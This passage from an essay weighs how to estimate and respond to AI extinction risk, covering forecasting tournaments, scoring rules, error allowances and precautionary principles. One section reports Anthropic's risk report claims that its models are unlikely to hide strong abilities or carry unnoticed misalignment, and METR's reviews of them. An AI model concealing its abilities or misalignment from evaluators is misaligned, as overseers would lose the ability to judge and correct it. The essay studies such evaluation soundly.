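Critics also charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and criticises.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June. Participants were assigned to read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. The researchers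 had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
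| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (first) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

Only the −0.42 result supports the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. If anything, people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about present harms. Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

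This is good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or misinformation. It is less informative about the version most critics care about, because a participant can raise both ratings without giving anything up, while a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. That is the reverse of what the distraction charge predicts, though it is only one state in one year.

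### The fatalist

The cultural theory of risk offers one account of why some people think caution is futile. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the theory in *Risk and Culture* (1982), which argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the way of life they prefer. Later versions sort people by how tightly others' rules constrain them and how strongly they belong to a group. Fatalists are tightly constrained but belong to no group that could help them. They see the world as a lottery and find little point in planning for disasters. The theory is suggestive but predicts individual opinions poorly. When the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg tested it on survey data in the 1990s, cultural type explained only around 5 to 10% of the variation in how people rated risks.

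Douglas and Wildavsky's description of the fatalist as powerless fits some AI fatalists badly, because people who run or finance AI companies are among those best able to change what happens. When such people call the technology inevitable, the claim gives them a convenient excuse not to try to stop it. A cynic about motives should be quick to notice this, as Karpf is. He thinks that money drives the development of AI, that regulation changes where the money is, and that nothing about the outcome is inevitable.

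Amodei is partly fatalist about AI. He rejects the idea that it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how people build and govern it. But he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström describes three ways to avoid a catastrophe: AI progress may stall, alignment may turn out to be easy, or people may halt the race. He says that opponents of a halt are implicitly betting on one of the first two, unless they think a halt is impossible, a position he dismisses as "fatalistic and self-fulfilling crap". This criticism applies when each side would hold back if it expected the other to, but not when a rival would go ahead whatever anyone believed.

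The hydrogen bomb may have been a case of that second kind. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build one. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought outsiders could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. According to accounts of the decisive meeting in January 1950, President Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and concluded that the United States had no choice. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

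Soviet physicists had begun work on the bomb before Truman made his decision, which is evidence against calling that decision a self-fulfilling prophecy, although he never tried the pledge. One of those physicists, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on. Sakharov was guessing, though from a better position than most. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, so competition did not always override caution, even between them.

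Restraint held much better with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production, and soon strengthened the treaty to require a phase-out. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. Countries in the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with those that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, and researchers later traced them largely to eastern China. The emissions fell sharply after the discovery.

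DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits on them in 1986, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Historians disagree about how much the prospect of those sales influenced the company, but the ozone layer benefited from the Montreal Protocol whatever DuPont's reasons were.

The Montreal Protocol shows that competition does not always defeat caution, but it gives less hope for AI. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, while a company or country that gives up a more capable AI system has no equivalent substitute. The treaty also came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. An agreement that took as long would arrive in 2036, but Häggström thinks there is a real risk that AI will have wiped out humanity by the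 early 2030s.

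## How the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe is estimated

Khan, Shapira and Häggström cannot check their estimates of the danger from AI against past cases, because humans have never gone extinct. The methods of weather and election forecasters, who have past results to check against, help to explain what is missing when an event has no precedent.

### How to score a forecaster

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, and so on. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a well-calibrated forecaster may still not be useful. For example, if it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

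Researchers use scoring rules that reward forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Scores closer to zero are better, and the same 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

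Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The rules differ most in how they penalize false certainty. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, their Brier score for that question is 1, which good forecasts on other questions can offset. Their logarithmic score is minus infinity, so their average is also minus infinity, however well they forecast other questions.

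The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules are poor ways to judge forecasts of rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it a one-in-a-million chance. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores differ by 0.0001 and their logarithmic scores by about 0.01, although one forecast is 10,000 times the other.

### Where a probability can come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by appealing to past frequencies, a model the sceptic also trusts, or the forecaster's own judgement.

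Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. They must decide which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice of comparison matters more for political events. A country leaving the euro would be unprecedented, but a forecaster could compare it with other withdrawals from international agreements, or with failed negotiations of any kind. People have compared human extinction caused by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these comparisons helps resolve forecasters' main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

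A good model can replace a long record of past events. Someone who knows that a die is evenly weighted can work out the chance of a six without rolling it. Some researchers have tried to model AI progress by assuming that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and even if it were right, it would not establish whether people could control the machine.

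Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impacts are the only extinction risk whose probability can be estimated by combining observed frequencies with models. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. They then use data from nuclear tests and physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture worldwide.

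A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that asteroid risk also has a baseline, which is the probability of an impact if nobody tried to prevent it. A government can use that probability to decide whether to pay for a defence. AI has no such baseline, because it poses no danger unless people build it, and the people who build it also work on making it controllable. A forecaster who puts the danger at 1% may be assuming that governments will act in time. If so, a government that cited the 1% as a reason to do nothing would be reasoning in a circle.

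### The case against using extinction forecasts

That leaves judgement. In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, some of them experts in relevant fields and others "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions. They spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

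| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of eight, and the experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the written explanations contained much the same speculation anyone might offer. For example, AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold and accidentally wipe out humanity, or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

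Some critics object to governments using estimates of existential risk from AI, but not to forecasting as an academic activity. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so someone must be able to explain where an estimate came from. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

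Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to respond to the argument that a forecaster with a long record of success might deserve trust without giving an explanation. F and G answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know them. F reports every probability exactly, while G does the same but never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many questions it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

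The floor, ε = 0.01, matters only for the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below it. On those questions, F's average advantage is about ε/4 under the logarithmic score and ε²/3 under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is about ε²/4 and ε³/3, or 0.000025 and 0.0000003. Individual scores vary by chance with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N questions has a standard error of √(0.1/N). For the advantage to be distinguishable from chance, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴ (about a hundred million questions) under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (about a trillion) under the Brier score.

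A forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks could be detected, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor conclude, because the enormous number of questions required depends on their set-up. If F and G answered the same questions, as people in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Checking calibration directly would take even fewer. Suppose G says 1% on 300 independent questions where the true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of the events will happen, but if 1% were correct, the chance of that would be only 5%.

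Researchers could therefore use forecasts of a few hundred comparable rare events to show that a forecaster's lowest probabilities are too high. But they have no collection of events that resemble extinction by AI, and someone who is well calibrated on earthquakes and coups may not be well calibrated on this risk. The lack of comparable events is a better reason to doubt these estimates than the arithmetic of scoring.

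### How the forecasters have done since

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

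Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

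The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but participants' accuracy on 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing earlier research in which trained forecasters had beaten experts, wrote that anyone who gives these estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' figures. Thirty-eight questions are too few to show that the AI experts are right about extinction, but the results give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figure.

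More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Forecasters think that how fast AI improves is related to how dangerous it is, though a person can be wrong about the first and right about the second.

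In May and June 2026, researchers asked a panel of AI experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' answers with no scenario specified, along with forecasts that four leading AI models made in September.

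| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2022, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much less severe than extinction. Estimates depend heavily on how severe an event must be to count. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

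AI models are now very good at forecasting ordinary events, and in July 2026 one matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of question. One example is how one event would change the chance of another, which anyone comparing policies needs to know. For now, an AI model's estimate of 6% has the same weakness as an expert's estimate of 2%, because neither is supported by a record of comparable catastrophes.

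### Not knowing the risk does not make it low

Another reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether unreliable forecasts could understate the danger as easily as overstate it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set those reasons aside because they place the burden of evidence on people who want to restrict freedom.

That is a view about who bears the burden of proof. It may be a good rule for a free society, but it is not evidence that the danger is small, and people put at risk without their consent could ask for a burden of proof that protects them. *Big bang, low bar* makes a related point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when a choice is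 unavoidable and doing nothing is just one of the options.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They can believe this without knowing how large the risk is, just as someone can know that brakes prevent accidents without knowing how many accidents there will be. But their prediction also lacks a record of similar cases to support it, so it should meet the standard of justification they ask of others.

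They also think that forecasters have an incentive to report high figures. A forecaster who is unsure of the right figure gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the possible figures, which can be far above the median. Someone who gives equal weight to 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% has a median of 0.1% and an average of about 3.4%. But an expected-value calculation requires the average. In the worked example, where the break-even probability was about 0.99%, the project would be rejected on the average but approved on the median. Nearly all of that average comes from the weight on the 10% figure, which is a guess. It would make sense to examine the case for the 10% figure more closely, but not to assume that the true figure is at the bottom of the range.

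### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Some safety reports give probabilities too small to believe. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses how to interpret a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound, but the chance that a careful argument contains a serious mistake may be far larger than one in a billion.

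Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the total probability is the sum of those two cases:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X|A), which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would still have only a one in a thousand chance of happening if it were. Then

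P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

One in a thousand is a fairly lenient estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted. Many other flawed papers are never retracted. Scientists can make a mistake in the calculation, leave something out of their model, or rely on a background theory that is wrong. Studies of hospitals, where people have every reason to be careful, imply that staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

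Physicists had already faced this problem with a particle collider in New York State. Some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space and the stars have survived. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument was about 0.3%.

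The argument from the Earth's survival had a flaw. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and got an even lower figure, below one in a trillion a year. A faulty argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula also needs P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

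That term is the formula's weak point, because nobody knows what value to give it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider, a later machine near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. Such a figure can't include the chance that physicists have misunderstood black holes. If that chance were one in 10,000, and the probability of destruction in that case were one in a million, the combined probability would be one in ten billion. That is 10³⁰ times the physicist's figure, and the one in a million is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection to adding an allowance for error to a forecast, since no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong.

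Ord and colleagues answer several other objections. One is that a mistake could have made the estimate too high as easily as too low. That is true in general, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be much higher and only slightly lower. Another objection is that their own argument might be flawed. Even if there were a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should therefore believe the report, the other 10% would still raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million. To reduce the allowance for error, they recommend supporting the same conclusion with several independent arguments, so that the others remain if one fails. The main safety study of black holes at the Geneva collider used three.

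The formula makes little difference to an estimate of a few per cent, which is where most forecasts about AI lie, but it does change estimates close to 100%. Suppose an argument implies a 95% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A reader who thinks the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and who would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it were, should arrive at an estimate of about 70%.

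### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might make the air so hot that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon judged this extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were larger at every temperature, even though they had assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse very readily.

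They were right. But on 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands, and it yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 its designers had predicted. Most of the fuel's lithium was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as inert. In the explosion it broke up and produced more fuel for fusion. Ord and colleagues report that fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and that one of the fishermen died. They class the wrong prediction as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the relevant physics but left out an important reaction.

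Konopinski and his colleagues were more cautious than the designers of Castle Bravo, because they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger and showed that the air would still not ignite, while the designers tried to predict the most likely yield. Deliberately pessimistic assumptions can compensate for many errors, but not for leaving out a reaction that nobody thought of. The Castle Bravo prediction failed because it left out such a reaction.

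Someone using the formula in 1945 might have put the chance that the argument against the atmosphere igniting was flawed at 1%, and the chance of ignition if it was flawed at one in a thousand. The probability of ignition would then be one in 100,000. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that is 23,000 expected deaths, not counting people who might have been born later. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped if the risk had been more than about three in a million. The probability from these invented but reasonable figures is about three times his limit, even though ignition was impossible.

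### A company's estimate of its own risk

AI companies now publish arguments of this kind about their own products. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models "very low" in February 2026 and raised the rating to "low" in August (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they are hiding, that severe misalignment the company has failed to notice is very unlikely to pervade their behaviour, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Ord and colleagues would ask how likely each claim is to be mistaken, and how dangerous the models would be if it were.

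Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October in the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk had been low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would have given the same rating even if the risk had been higher, the rating is weak evidence that the risk was low.

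Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on another part of the February report, about the risks of AI automating AI research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

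The October reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in aligning the models. The main reason will weaken as the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time with much fuller access to the company's data. But METR thought it plausible that by July the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

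## The precautionary principle as a decision rule

Governments have to decide whether to permit, restrict or forbid a technology even when nobody can reliably estimate its danger. West German lawmakers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they suspected that certain pollutants were damaging forests and seas but scientists could not yet prove it. They restricted some of the substances anyway and called their reasoning the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, usually translated as "precautionary principle". *Vorsorge* means taking care in advance. In 1987, ministers from the countries around the North Sea agreed that they might have to limit discharges of the most dangerous substances before anyone had clear evidence that those substances caused harm.

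Hans Jonas made a more ambitious case for precaution in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought decision-makers should give more weight to a forecast of doom than to a forecast of bliss when a technology could affect the whole future of humanity. Mistakes in evolution are tolerable, he argued, because it proceeds in small steps, while modern technology advances in large steps that leave little time for correction. The people who start a technology may also be unable to stop it later.

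Jonas also argued that people may stake their own property on a bet, but not everything that belongs to everyone else. He made an exception for a statesman, who may risk a nation's existence to avert something even worse, but never to improve a tolerable life, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

Jonas's rule is about how to act, so someone can follow it while believing that the good forecast is more probable. It gives no guidance when both options come with a forecast of catastrophe. In Deutsch's example, a society that has given up research might fail to stop a plague or an asteroid, so giving up research also comes with a bad forecast. Jonas allows an exception for averting a greater evil, but it could be used to justify the gambles he wanted to rule out.

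### From Rio to Wingspread

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, as an often-quoted version of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use gaps in the scientific evidence to justify delaying cost-effective precautions.

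The Rio text does not oblige anyone to act. It removes lack of full certainty as an excuse for inaction but leaves other excuses, such as cost. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see the text as more than a truism, because no reasonable decision rule would require full certainty before recommending a cost-effective measure.

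He is right about decision theory, but people do demand proof in politics, as CFC manufacturers did for years. The Rio text gives officials an answer to such demands. Elliott (2022), in *Precautionary Principles*, suggests treating the principle as a very general concept that people can rally around to demand change. Such a concept can help campaigners but may not help a regulator choose between two pesticides.

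In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the principle. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It requires precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

How strict the Wingspread version is depends on what counts as proof. To show with 95% confidence that a product kills fewer than one user in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 users without a single death. That is feasible for a vaccine, but no company can run such a trial of a technology whose feared harm is human extinction. If proof of safety requires such statistical evidence, the Wingspread version would prohibit every technology that anyone credibly suspects of threatening humanity. If a convincing argument is enough, someone has to decide which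 arguments are convincing, and well-informed people can disagree widely, as they do in their estimates of extinction risk from AI.

Most versions of the principle have three parts. A harm condition specifies how bad the threat must be, a knowledge condition how much evidence of it is needed, and a remedy what to do when a case meets both conditions. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the principle notoriously difficult to define, and comparing these parts across versions shows why. The last row of the table is a version he discusses.

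| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN World Charter for Nature, 1982 | Potential adverse effects on nature | The effects are not fully understood | Do not proceed |
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects are not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
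| Steel | A catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity |

Lawmakers can make the precautionary principle stricter by letting a smaller harm or weaker evidence trigger it, or by demanding a harsher remedy. Two versions can't always be ranked by strictness, because one may be stricter about harm and the other about evidence. Two people can therefore both support the principle and disagree about nearly every case.

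### When precaution forbids itself

The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm attacked the principle in a 2002 paper about extending the human lifespan. They argued that delaying a treatment to avoid possible harm also causes harm, because people die whom the treatment would have saved. Following a rule against risking serious harm would therefore break that rule. In 2003, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about regulation. Closing nuclear power stations may increase coal burning, and longer drug trials keep medicines from patients. If regulators apply the principle to every option, including doing nothing, it forbids them all.

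This paradox defeats some versions of the principle. Harris and Holm wrote their own formulation, which requires officials to effectively prevent any possibility of serious harm, even if the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. On their reading, the inventor of apple pie should have stopped after the first one, since people have choked on it. But the Rio text imposes no such duty, and campaigners have mostly invoked the principle against dangers such as the loss of the ozone layer.

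Harris and Holm also argued that precaution would have stopped genetically modified crops at the start, when uncertainty about them was greatest, so nobody could have collected the evidence that they were safe. The usual answer is to proceed in stages. A greenhouse experiment risks much less than a field trial, and a field trial risks less than planting a whole region, so a regulator can allow each stage on the evidence from the one before and keep the option of stopping. This answer works well for crops but less well for an engineered virus, because an escape from a small laboratory could do as much damage as one from a large laboratory.

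Steel deals with the paradox by requiring precautions to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions.

A very strict version of the precautionary principle bans any activity with a conceivable route to serious harm. This version fails the consistency test because it bans nuclear power but also bans closing nuclear power stations, since smoke from the coal burned instead would kill people. Under the version in the last row of the table, governments should restrict greenhouse gas emissions because continued emissions could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. A gradually rising carbon tax passes because it has no comparable route to catastrophe. Banning all fossil fuels tomorrow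 fails because farms and hospitals depend on them, and mass starvation would be a real possibility.

The test removes the paradox whenever one option has a plausible route to catastrophe and another does not. People who disagree about AI often disagree about which options have such a route. Yudkowsky and Soares see no catastrophe in a halt to development, while Aaronson thinks AI might save humanity from other threats. If he is right that those threats are also plausible, the version in the table both restricts AI development and forbids stopping it, so someone has to compare the sizes of the dangers.

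### Rules reserved for catastrophes

Other philosophers have kept a strict remedy but limited it to certain cases. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) notes that people often deny that a single overarching precautionary principle could exist, but increasingly defend a principle that applies only to possible catastrophes. It traces this approach to a 2006 paper by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner.

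Gardiner started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Rawls had recommended it only in special circumstances, which do not include Harsanyi's example of a traveller who refuses to board a plane. Gardiner turned those circumstances into conditions for using the rule. Decision-makers should follow maximin if they have no reliable probabilities, if they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum it guarantees, and if the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. He added that the dangers must be realistic, which excludes invented ones.

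Climate change is a natural test. Consider a choice between letting emissions continue and cutting them fast enough to keep warming below 2°C.

- **Unreliable probabilities.** This condition is partly met. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the planet by 2 to 5°C. Scientists have much less idea of the chance that warming will shut down a major ocean current or destroy an ice sheet.
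- **Little interest in further gains.** The IPCC's models put the cost of a 2°C limit at 1.3 to 2.7% of world output in 2050, in an economy at least twice the size of the one in 2020. A rich country could give that up without much loss. A family with no electricity might care a great deal about cheap coal power.
- **Unacceptable outcomes.** Several degrees of warming could make large regions uninhabitable. For maximin to favour the cuts, their own worst outcome must be better than that, which is likely for gradual cuts and doubtful for an overnight ban.
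- **Realistic dangers.** Physicists understand the greenhouse effect well, and geologists have found evidence of ice sheets collapsing in the past.

Gardiner's conditions therefore give a good case for substantial emissions cuts by rich countries, provided that poor ones get help with the cost. The conditions fit AI less well because many people expect enormous gains from it, and someone who hopes that AI will cure most diseases cannot honestly claim to care little about those gains.

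The conditions also make maximin differ less from expected-value reasoning than it seems to. In the worked example, where building was worth +100 if all went well and −10,000 if it didn't, suppose the decision-makers care so little about the gain that they value it at 1. The break-even probability falls from about 0.99% to 0.01%, so expected-value reasoning would also reject the project unless the risk was below one in 10,000. The two rules would then disagree only about risks smaller than that. The disagreement still matters, because people who lack reliable probabilities may be unable to tell whether a risk is that small.

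A few years after attacking precaution in general, Sunstein proposed a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should take special measures against the worst scenarios even when they can't judge the probabilities reliably. He argued that people often fail to appreciate how much even an unlikely catastrophe adds to the expected loss, and that politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits decades later. A mild form of the principle only requires regulators to count the whole expected loss. A stronger form also requires them to pay for a margin of safety, as households do when they buy insurance that costs more than their average claims. In the worked example, doubling the weight on the loss would lower the break-even probability to about 0.5%. Sunstein still wanted regulators to consider what the precautions cost, and he gave no formula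 for the size of the margin.

### Ruin and repeated exposure

The statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb and four co-authors reserved precaution for ruin, meaning total and irreversible loss, in a 2014 paper called *The Precautionary Principle*. Someone who loses a tenth of their money on each of several bets can recover, but someone who loses everything has to stop playing. If each exposure carries a chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* independent exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

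1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

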